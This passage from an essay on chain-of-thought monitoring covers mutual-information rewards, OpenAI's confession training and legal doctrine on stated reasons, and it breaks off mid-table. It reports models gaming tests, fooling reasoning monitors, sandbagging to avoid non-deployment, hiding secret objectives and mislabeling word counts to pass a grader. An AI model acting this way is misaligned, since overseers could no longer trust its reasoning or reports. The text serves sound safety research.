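Y is the property of the output that the monitor cares about, such as whether the program cheats. The first term on the right is what the reasoning reveals about Y, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. A chain of thought could specify the algorithm and every variable name without giving any hint of cheating. Even when the reasoning contains the relevant information, a monitor can misread it or misjudge what counts as cheating.

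Anwar and Bakker turned this quantity into a reward. As in DeepSeek's method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and attempt i earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are the attempt's reasoning and output, |oᵢ| is the length of the output, n is the number of attempts, and π is the probability that the model assigns. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after the reasoning that actually came before it. The second measures how likely the same output is, on average, after the reasoning from each of the n attempts. An attempt scores well if its output fits its own reasoning better than it fits the others'.

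In the coding example, suppose the reasoning describes a real program in two of four attempts and hard-coding in the other two. If a real program has a probability of 0.9 after the first kind of reasoning and 0.1 after the second, its average probability is 0.5. Ignoring length, an attempt that describes a real program and writes one earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four attempts give the same description of a real program, the probability of any code after its own reasoning equals its average probability, so the reward is log 1, or zero, whatever code follows.

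Without a cap, the model could raise its average reward by improving only reasoning that was already informative. Anwar and Bakker therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the less informative attempts.

The model could also cheat easily by beginning its reasoning with "Okay" before every hard-coded answer and with "Right" before every real program. Anyone who knew the code could predict the output perfectly, but the reasoning would give a monitor no information. Anwar and Bakker therefore require the model to produce roughly what the original model would have produced after the same prompt and reasoning. This makes it hard for the model to give "Okay" a private meaning, because the word had no such meaning in the original model's reasoning. To earn more reward, the model has to write the kind of reasoning that already led the original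 model to different outputs.

A limit on the model's overall mix of outputs would not serve this purpose, because the model could keep cheating at the same rate while changing what its words meant. The limit that Anwar and Bakker chose lets the model cheat less, but only by reasoning differently.

### Does it work?

In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on tasks with built-in loopholes while also rewarding reasoning that a monitor found innocent. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. When the researchers added a reward based on mutual information, the model unlearned the cheating. On mathematics problems where any negative number counted as correct, adding that reward prevented cheating from emerging. On a third task, translating mathematical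 statements into the formal language Lean, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, about the reward to see whether the model would exploit it, for example by copying the answer into its reasoning. When the prompt explained that the grader rewarded predictable answers, the share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Outright attempts to game the grader remained at about 1%, and the researchers judged that the copying made no meaningful difference to the average mutual information. Still, the increase in copying suggests that a model that understood the reward could change its reasoning a good deal.

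Anwar and Bakker then asked whether the method could repair reasoning damaged by other training. One source of damage is compression, in which a developer rewards shorter reasoning to save computing. This is fairly common. Moonshot's length penalty on Kimi K2, for example, left that model with reasoning of at most a paragraph. Anwar and Bakker compressed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by penalising long responses whenever all attempts at a question were correct. The median length of its reasoning on graduate-level science questions fell from 681 tokens to 230.

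Compression reduced monitorability modestly. A judge model's combined score for the completeness and readability of the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell more, from 77.9% to 58.8%. The compressed model tended to leave out the checking in its reasoning. Given ten statements about neural networks, for example, it noted that many were false and picked the true one. After the repair training, it explained why it rejected most of the others.

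The repair recovered 56.3% of the lost average monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in tokens. It recovered 23.6% on the mathematics problems, which the model hadn't trained on. But simply rewarding the model for writing more was competitive in this experiment, so these figures alone are weak evidence for using mutual information. Compression had also roughly doubled the model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, after adjusting for length. The repair made the reasoning more complete but did not reduce that ability.

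The second repair, by Anwar and Bakker, is more impressive. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then applied their method and counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

| | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly | Cheats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
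| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The reasoning in the second and third rows is almost equally long, so length explains little of the improvement between them. Cheats that the monitor missed fell from about 85 of every 100 attempts before the repair to about 17 afterwards. Most of that drop came from less cheating, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats.

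The last row shows the results without the limit. The monitor detected more cheats but raised five times as many false alarms, and the model solved fewer than half as many tasks honestly. This version scores higher on Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability, at about 0.44 against 0.36, so a developer who wanted only a monitorable model might prefer it, though not one who also wanted working code.

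The repaired model cheated less although the reward did not directly target cheating. To find out why, Anwar and Bakker gave the damaged and repaired models each other's chains of thought. Given the same reasoning, the two wrote much the same code. The repaired model did better because it wrote different reasoning, which would also have led the damaged model to write correct code. The damaged model often described a general solution and then hard-coded the answers. Training discouraged such mismatches, and one way to avoid them was to do the work honestly.

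They found a similar pattern in a model that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and keep its plans out of its reasoning. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

In all three experiments, the researchers had caused the damage themselves. They also tried the method on a small reasoning model they had not damaged, using requests for harmful help. A monitor had to predict from part of the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set of requests and by about five points on each of two others, even though the reasoning became slightly shorter. This is the best evidence that the method can improve ordinary reasoning as well as repair bad reasoning, but the model was far smaller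 than the models companies most need to monitor.

### What an informative text can leave out

Anwar and Bakker's largest model has 120 billion parameters, but they ran most of the cheating and safety experiments on models with about seven billion. The tasks were single questions or conversations. Applying the method to an agent that takes many steps would take much more computation, because the training has to score each output against the reasoning from the other attempts. Nobody has yet shown that the gains last through further training or hold up when a model is trying to evade the monitor. Anwar and Bakker cite Google DeepMind's report on one of its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Training might make a model more inclined to reveal its reasoning without reducing its ability to hide it.

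The method also only partly avoids the main objection to grading the reasoning. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor looks for. But the developer can no longer treat the reasoning as evidence unaffected by training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests training on some of the available signals and saving the rest for evaluation. Under that plan, a developer could train for mutual information but never on a monitor's verdicts. This would probably be safer than training on both, though a model might satisfy both by learning to write predictable, harmless-looking reasoning.

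A harder problem is that the training rewards information about the output, while a monitor may want information about the model. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when someone wants to find out, for instance, whether a model knows it is being tested. Suppose two models always answer a certain question honestly, one because it avoids deception and the other because it suspects a test. If the second writes down its suspicion, a reader can predict its answer no better than before, so writing it down does not increase the reward. Mentioning the suspicion would increase the reward only on prompts where the suspicion sometimes changes what the model does.

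In the anti-scheming test, the model's remarks about being evaluated helped the researchers judge how far to trust an apparently good result. Before release, developers most need to know the motives of a model that behaves well throughout its tests, but a reward for predictable behaviour gives such a model little reason to reveal them.

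## The case for leaving the reasoning private and grading a separate account

A developer who wants an honest account of a model's conduct can ask for one separate from the reasoning. The model would reason without any grader reading the text, give its answer, and then write a statement about what it had done. The developer would grade that statement only for honesty. A chain of thought is partly working memory and partly something people read, and this proposal gives readers a separate text. Judges similarly deliberate in private and then publish their reasons.

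OpenAI has tried the idea under the name "confessions".

### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof of concept in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to report its own failings. The training works like this:

1. The model receives an ordinary training task, reasons about it and answers.
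2. In about a quarter of cases, according to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a message from the developer then asks the model for a confession.
3. The model writes a report in three parts. It lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
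4. A separate grader scores the report for completeness and accuracy. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, lists what this grader sees: the user's request, the response and the confession.
5. The score rewards or penalises only the confession, never the answer.

In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It noted in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labeled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" even when those counts were wrong, which helped it get past a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported not meeting the word counts.

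In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the confession to an anonymous tip line. The model can report its own cheating, collect a reward for the report and keep whatever it earned by cheating. They expect it to confess because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie.

Their example is a coding problem so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance. Cheating therefore has the higher expected reward. The confession's grader might also accept a false denial half the time. But an honest admission is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the trick it used. If the grader accepts the admission 90% of the time and each text can earn one point, admitting the hack earns 0.9 on average and denying it earns 0.5.

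Now suppose that a model also lost the point for its answer when it admitted cheating. A model that cheated and admitted it would earn 0.9, while one that cheated and denied it would earn 1, with 0.5 for the answer and 0.5 for the denial. Hiding the cheating would then earn more, as it did for the penalised model in OpenAI's coding experiment, which stopped writing about its hacks. Keeping the rewards separate also prevents the opposite problem. If the reward for confessing also trained the answer, a model might learn to misbehave in some easily verified way so that it had something to confess.

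### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were designed to provoke misconduct such as scheming, hacking and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all attempts. This figure doesn't show what share of the misconduct went unconfessed. A model would score 4.4% if it misbehaved in 44% of attempts and failed to confess in a tenth of those, or if it misbehaved in 4.4% of attempts and never confessed.

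*The Batch* gives more detail. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The evaluations covered following instructions, resisting attempts to get around its safety rules, accuracy, and an impossible task, which was to write a program that took essentially no time to run. Five of them tested for hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact:

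| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in about a fifth of the answers where it hadn't. These rates give a score of about 0.74 on the measure of monitorability that Guan and colleagues use.

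It is less clear how much of this is due to the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. Where the model had behaved well, training made little difference. Where it had misbehaved, the trained model was significantly more likely to say that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure. It may have become more honest, or more careful in checking its own work. Almost all the confessions that missed something did so because an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about GPT-5 Thinking, but it means the tests contained few deliberate lies for the training to correct.

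### What the developer gains

The scheme is attractive because it gives the developer a statement to hold the model to without rewarding the model for tidying its reasoning. A confession has to go through the instructions one by one and scores lower if it omits something, whereas a chain of thought can't be faulted for an omission because nobody told the model what to include.

A model may disclose what it did only when asked directly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Chinese journalist Li Jia's *When AI Starts to "Lie"* describes one model that could not find the data it needed, invented plausible historical figures and did not reveal this until someone explicitly asked.

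Confessions might also remain useful if models' reasoning stops being readable. They still worked when GPT-5 Thinking had answered without any chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that when told to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chain of thought. Barak and colleagues point out that the same network writes both the answer and the confession, so the confession can draw on internal computation that the model never put into words. They haven't yet measured how much this helps.

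Confession training also needs no answer key, unlike rewards based on a monitor's verdict, so OpenAI can add confessions to all its ordinary reinforcement learning instead of only to special tests of honesty.

In return, the developer has to leave admitted misconduct unpunished. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less useful if developers used them to train away bad behaviour, because this would favour models that misbehave and lie about it as well as models that behave well. People who object to ignoring a plan to cheat in the chain of thought can object to this for the same reason. The developer can still use a confession to find and fix a faulty test, but OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour and do not prevent it.

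### What a model can know about itself

A model's confession can only include information the model has. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, for example whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour equally well. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking models about themselves also made them understate harmful behaviour.

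A confession is an easier task, because the model reports on an answer it has already written and can reread. It can recount the words in the chef's letter, but so could another model, so for faults of this kind a confession is mostly a convenience. The model might, however, have information that no other model has about why it did something. *Split Personality Training* (2026) offers some evidence for this, citing experiments that link models' reports about themselves to their internal states.

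OpenAI's test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows how a confession can leave out the motive. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It fully confessed less often after training than before. In most of the cases counted as misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline, but the motive is the important part for someone worried about scheming.

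In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) got GPT-4.1 to reveal secret objectives that it would otherwise have lied about. They trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a student it was tutoring to receive a suspicious link, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked whether it had hidden goals, the original model always denied it, while the trained model almost always admitted it and almost never claimed a hidden goal when it had none. Detection rose from 0 to 0.98 on a 0-to-1 scale that accounts for both missed goals and false admissions.

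This is better evidence than OpenAI's that training a model to make small admissions can carry over to serious ones. However, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it had been given. A goal picked up during training would not be written down anywhere.

### What the grader can check

The confession's grader has no access to the truth either, so a model might learn to fool it. To test this, OpenAI used the same weak grader for answers and confessions on the word-count tasks. As training went on, the model got better at getting wrong answers past the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its failures. Even a grader that counts badly can confirm a wrong count once the confession points it out.

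A reader who replied to Barak and colleagues argued that this will hold only to a limited extent. Instead of learning to tell the truth, a model could learn to say what a human checker would conclude from the visible evidence. Both habits earn the same reward when the checker can see the fault. But if the model has tampered with a measurement in a way that no checker would notice, the second habit produces a confession that reports no problem, and verifying that confession is as hard as checking the answer itself.

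Another reader replied that if the tasks are varied enough, the model can't know exactly what a checker will notice, so guessing is risky. The objector allows that confessions can help while models are bad at predicting which lies will go undetected, but expects them to help little with far more capable models. The word-count experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the fault was plainly visible.

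Research on lie detectors also gives reason for caution. FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the training examples were not freshly generated by the model itself, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Confession training doesn't meet the second condition, because it uses the model's own fresh attempts. Good detectors are also hard to build. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely did better than models that were only told to look for lies.

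### One network, several texts

The same network produces the reasoning, the answer and the confession, so training any of them can change the others. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as one possible reason that reasoning could become harder to monitor even when no grader reads it. Not applying the confession's reward to the answer removes the direct incentive to hide misconduct, but training on confessions still changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

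Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the training in *Spilling the Beans* made the model commit more factual errors on questions like those in its training. The training examples included the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so the extra errors may have come from training on the wrong answers rather than on the admissions. *Split Personality Training* prevents the honest reporter's training from changing how the main model behaves by putting the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works.

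A confession is also a poor substitute for the reasoning in some respects. Barak and colleagues gave monitors the confession, the chain of thought or both. Monitors with the confession often did worse than monitors with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests were about whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a model would not naturally confess to. A confession also has a fixed format, so it may miss misconduct that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore want developers to use both confessions and the chain of thought.

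### Where the three positions part

The choice between leaving the reasoning alone, training it directly and grading a separate account depends largely on four questions:

1. **Do required reasons improve decisions?** If officials mostly learn to write better justifications, that counts against training the reasoning. It is also a warning about confessions, although their graders reward admitting a fault and not defending a decision.
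2. **How much pressure does damage?** If a little accidental grading does as much harm as the penalty in OpenAI's coding experiment, a near-total ban is sensible. If only strong or badly aimed pressure does, a ban gives up useful training for little benefit.
3. **Does untouched reasoning stay informative?** People who would keep graders away from the reasoning depend on this most. Those who favour confessions depend on it less, since they would have a second text to read. If reasoning becomes uninformative anyway, developers have less to lose by training it.
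4. **Does evidence about officials apply to models?** If training a model is too unlike criticising an official, even a clear finding about judges or agencies would say little about what a developer should do.

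## Why law requires reasons and why lawyers distrust them

The law doesn't require every decision-maker to give reasons. An American criminal jury announces only "guilty" or "not guilty", and a trial judge ruling on an objection may say only "sustained" or "overruled". But appeals courts usually publish opinions in their important cases, and a government agency must have stated its grounds for a decision that ends up in court. People who go to court seem to want reasons. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, recounts that the federal appeals court in Washington once offered an immediate decision to parties who would do without an opinion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge there, reported that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years on the court.

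People may want reasons even if giving reasons doesn't improve decisions. Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether it does.

### How reasons could discipline a decision

Having to write an opinion may make a judge think harder. Schwartzman argues that judges who publish their reasons have more incentive to study the case, because they expect colleagues, higher courts and scholars to look for mistakes. Writing can also expose a gap in the reasoning that a judge didn't notice while only leaning toward a conclusion. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to defend a result and find that they can't.

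Schwartzman supports this mostly with testimony from people who know the courts. For example, he quotes William Richman and William Reynolds, who called unpublished opinions "dreadful in quality" and blamed a lack of accountability. But courts tend not to publish opinions they consider routine, and judges might have put less work into those cases anyway.

Frederick Schauer described a different kind of discipline in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a city official refuses to let a café put tables outside "because the pavement is less than two metres wide". The refusal affects one café, but the reason applies to every café on a narrow pavement, including one that belongs to the official's friend. The official can still treat the friend differently, but has to find a relevant difference and state it. Schauer saw this as a drawback as well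 as a benefit, because the official makes a commitment about later cases before seeing them. This is one explanation for why the law sometimes lets people decide without giving reasons.

This kind of discipline can work even on an official who didn't mean the reason they gave, because other people will hold them to it. It is weaker where nobody can check. *Insincere Rules* points out that courts rely on others to enforce their decisions and that higher courts can't review everything lower courts do, so judges have an incentive to announce rules they don't mean.

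Publishing reasons also lets people contribute knowledge the judge lacks. Judges depend mostly on the facts and arguments the parties give them. Once the reasons are public, someone else can supply a missing fact, the losing side can attack the reasoning on appeal, and a later court can take up the criticism. If a judge gives no reasons, critics have to guess at them and may refute an argument that played no part in the decision.

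### The realists' suspicion

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s doubted that written opinions show how judges decide. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that in a hard case he studied the materials, brooded over them and waited for a hunch about the right result. He supplied the reasoning later, in the opinion. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it.

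Deciding by hunch wouldn't by itself make a judge's reasons useless. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true before they prove it, and they give it up if they find a counterexample. Writing an opinion can test a hunch in the same way, if judges sometimes find that they can't defend it and change their minds. The realists' more damaging claim was that the law contains so many precedents, exceptions and ways of reading a statute that a competent writer can often defend either side. If so, judges will nearly always be able to write an opinion that supports their hunch, and having to write one will rarely change the result.

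The suspicion is still common. Miller (2026) describes sceptics who think forces outside the law typically move judges when they have discretion, whatever their written opinions say. Krotoszynski (2022) finds "constitutional makeweights" (a makeweight is something added to tip a scale) in how judges treat precedent, agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and affirmative action.

Judicial opinions should look well reasoned whichever side is right, so reading them won't settle the dispute. Researchers need to compare decisions made with and without a duty to explain them, and some have done this in experiments on judges. Courts have also had to decide how far to trust the reasons that officials and lawyers give them.

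### Holding an agency to its stated grounds

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, which controlled utility companies in thirteen states, began to reorganise under a new federal law. It needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval. While the Commission considered one plan after another, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, about 8% of the total. Under the last plan, those shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock.

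The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had laid down for people in positions of trust.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The majority found that the earlier court decisions did not forbid such purchases. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its long experience with reorganisations and the power managers have over them. The majority accepted that the Commission could have acted on that ground. But it hadn't, and a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Court sent the case back to the Commission.

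Courts are more forgiving of the reasons given by Congress and lower courts. Stack (2007) notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. The majority in *Chenery* explained the difference by who has the authority to decide. An appeals court can work out the correct legal ground itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the policy choice to the Commission, so judges who supplied their own policy reason would be making the Commission's choice.

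Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear. He wrote that the Court could make the Commission "use more words", but he couldn't see what they would add.

Four years later, he seemed to have a point. The Commission had reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and on the managers' conflict of interest. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the decision made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He observed that the majority had deferred to the Commission's accumulated experience on a problem the Commission had never faced before.

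The managers lost both times, so the duty to give proper reasons changed only the explanation. A defender of the rule could answer that the explanation mattered, because the Commission's first order presented its own policy as something the courts required, while in the second it had to take responsibility for the policy and defend it. The next company could then hold the Commission to what it said. The case also can't show how often agencies drop a plan before announcing it because their lawyers can't find a defensible reason. If the *Chenery* rule improves decisions, much of the improvement may come from these dropped plans, which courts never review.

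### A reason that was not the reason

*Chenery* specifies which reasons a court should examine, but not what the court should do when the stated reason is good enough yet appears to be false.

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records and predicted that the question would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%.

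In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the majority found nothing wrong with this explanation on its face, because Ross had weighed the evidence and the choice was his to make. But the government's internal papers showed that Ross had started working to add the question about a week after taking office, and the papers from that time did not mention the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request it. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question.

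The majority concluded that the only reason Ross had given seemed "to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. It said that courts require explanations so that judges and the public can examine an agency's real justifications, and that accepting invented ones would defeat the purpose.

The ruling is narrow. Officials may arrive with their minds made up, and they may have political motives that they don't mention. A court can't reject a stated reason merely because there were others. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, thought the evidence showed nothing beyond what the ruling allows. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now demand the government's papers to look for hidden motives.

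According to SCOTUSblog, the ruling left the administration free to try again, but the administration had told the justices that it needed to finalise the census form within days. It dropped the question that July, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought probably made the remaining lawsuits moot. Unlike in *Chenery*, rejecting the reason changed the outcome, though partly because of the deadline.

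The majority could tell the reason was contrived because it had evidence from outside the official explanation. The government had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, and the trial judge found that those pages alone showed the pretext. Much of that material dated from before Ross settled on his explanation. People who want to keep graders away from a model's chain of thought similarly value it as a record that training hasn't taught the model to make presentable.

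### Testing a lawyer's reason

Judges usually have no such file. When lawyers choose an American jury, each side can remove any number of people for a stated cause such as bias, and a limited number without giving a reason, using what are called peremptory challenges, as the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary* explains. At the burglary trial of James Batson, a Black man in Kentucky, the prosecutor used peremptory challenges to remove all four Black people from the panel, and an all-white jury convicted Batson.

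The U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) let defendants challenge such removals. The defendant must first point to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of removing Black jurors. The prosecutor must then give a neutral explanation related to the case. It need not justify removal for cause, but the prosecutor cannot simply deny discriminating or declare good faith. Nor may the prosecutor argue that Black jurors would probably favour a Black defendant. The trial judge then decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

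Under *Batson*, a lawyer has to explain striking a juror only after doing so, and only if someone objects, which leaves plenty of room for rationalization. Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the majority but predicted that the rule wouldn't end discrimination, because any prosecutor could easily invent a neutral reason. In earlier cases, prosecutors had given reasons that a judge could do little to test, such as that a juror had a son about the defendant's age, seemed "uncommunicative" or "never cracked a smile".

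Marshall also worried about prosecutors who believed their own explanations. A prosecutor might honestly find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" without noticing that he would not have thought this of a white juror who behaved the same way, and a judge with the same prejudice might agree. Marshall noted that prosecutors in 100 felony trials in Dallas County in 1983 and 1984 had removed 405 of 467 eligible Black jurors. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges altogether. The majority replied that it had no reason to think prosecutors would fail in their duty, an assumption researchers have since tested.

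### Why deliberation stays private

The law requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, but courts usually refuse to examine how officials reached those decisions. Supreme Court justices discuss their own cases with no clerks or staff present. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court objected to lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted before setting the rates that stockyard agents could charge. It said that judges may not be questioned that way and that officials deserve the same respect. The census case reaffirmed this rule, with an exception for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

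Agencies can also use the deliberative process privilege to withhold internal advice and drafts written before a decision. The usual argument for the privilege is that an adviser who expects outsiders to read a memo may leave out an awkward objection or a half-formed idea, and the decision will be worse for it. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers documents that lead up to a decision but not documents that explain a decision already made. An agency that adopts an internal memo as its official explanation can no longer keep the memo private.

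The argument about candour is plausible, but courts have mostly based it on common sense. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court appealed to "human experience" to explain why a president's advisers need confidentiality. It still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial. Confidentiality protects misconduct as well as frank advice, so the law makes exceptions. But advisers who think an exception might apply to them have a reason to be careful about what they write down.

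OpenAI makes a similar argument for keeping graders away from the chain of thought. But officials may become guarded as soon as they expect someone to read their notes, whereas reading a model's reasoning changes the model only if the findings feed back into training.

### Must a judge believe the reasons?

If deliberation stays private, the published reasons may differ from the ones that persuaded the judge. Legal scholars disagree about how much that matters.

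Schwartzman separates two duties that people often treat as one, sincerity and candour. Judges are sincere if they believe what they say and mean to say it. Candour also requires some disclosure, though people disagree about how much. In his example, three judges agree on the result of a case. One thinks either of two reasons would justify it, and prefers the first because it would extend the law in a direction he likes. His colleagues think the first reason is wrong. He bases the opinion on the second and doesn't mention the first. He is sincere, since he believes what he wrote, but he hasn't told readers everything.

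Sincerity alone allows a good deal of deception. Schwartzman repeats a story in which persecutors rowed up to Saint Athanasius on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed on.

Schwartzman argues that judges must give at least one reason that they believe is enough to justify the decision, and must not give any that they don't believe is enough. Courts have the force of the state behind them, so they owe the people they govern a justification that those people can examine. If a judge's real reasons differ from the stated ones, the public ends up debating the wrong reasons. But he doesn't require judges to disclose everything that influenced them.

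An obvious objection is that an argument's quality doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. The philosopher Martin Golding argued that whether a judge's decision is justified depends on how well the judge reasoned it, not on whether the judge sincerely held the reasons. Schwartzman grants that an insincere judge can give a sound justification, but replies that judges are more likely to give good reasons when they think the reasons are good. That seems right on average, though a skilled advocate can sometimes make a better case for a position than a believer can.

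Other critics, whose arguments Schwartzman lists, think honesty can do too much harm. A judge may need to compromise to hold a majority together, and a court that aired every doubt might lose public respect or find that people ignored its more controversial rulings. In a 2010 article on sincerity and reason-giving, Mathilde Cohen asked when legal decision makers may lie. Fallon's *A Theory of Judicial Candor* separates minimum duties, which include believing one's arguments and not misleading readers, from ideals that even the best judges don't fully meet.

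In the census case, Thomas observed that nothing proved Ross secretly thought the citizenship question wouldn't help enforce the Voting Rights Act. If Ross believed it would help and thought that was reason enough, he could have met Schwartzman's standard for judges, even though he had wanted the question before he had the reason. The majority was stricter in this respect because it compared the stated reason with how Ross had actually reached the decision, which is closer to what AI researchers mean by faithfulness.

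Sincerity also does not protect against the self-deception that worried Marshall. Schwartzman notes in passing that people who are mistaken about their own beliefs can still be sincere. A judge who follows a hunch, finds arguments for it and comes to believe them can write a sincere opinion that is also a rationalization. The legal scholar Scott Altman argued that judges should avoid looking too closely at how they decide. He thought many judges overestimate how far legal rules determine their decisions, but that this belief restrains them. He expected that judges who lost it through introspection would feel freer to do as they liked.

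## Do written reasons change judges' decisions? The experiments

Judges who find that an opinion "won't write" think that putting reasons on paper can change a result. The realists thought that a judge with a hunch would nearly always find reasons to justify it. Researchers test these claims by giving judges the same invented case, but telling some of them a legally irrelevant fact about one of the parties. They also vary whether and when the judges write reasons. If writing helps judges follow the law, the irrelevant fact should influence them less when they have to write before they decide.

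### The robbery and the bribe

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found this effect among serving judges in China. The details below come from an earlier version of the study, in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). 145 judges on short courses in Zhejiang province read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. As the men fled on a motorcycle, she drove after them to get her wallet back and hit the motorcycle, badly injuring one of them, who later died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter.

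Some judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, which had no bearing on self-defence. Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide immediately, write reasons before deciding, or wait at least a minute before deciding.

| | Average sentence, no bribe | Average sentence, bribe | Time taken | Confidence in decision |
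|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
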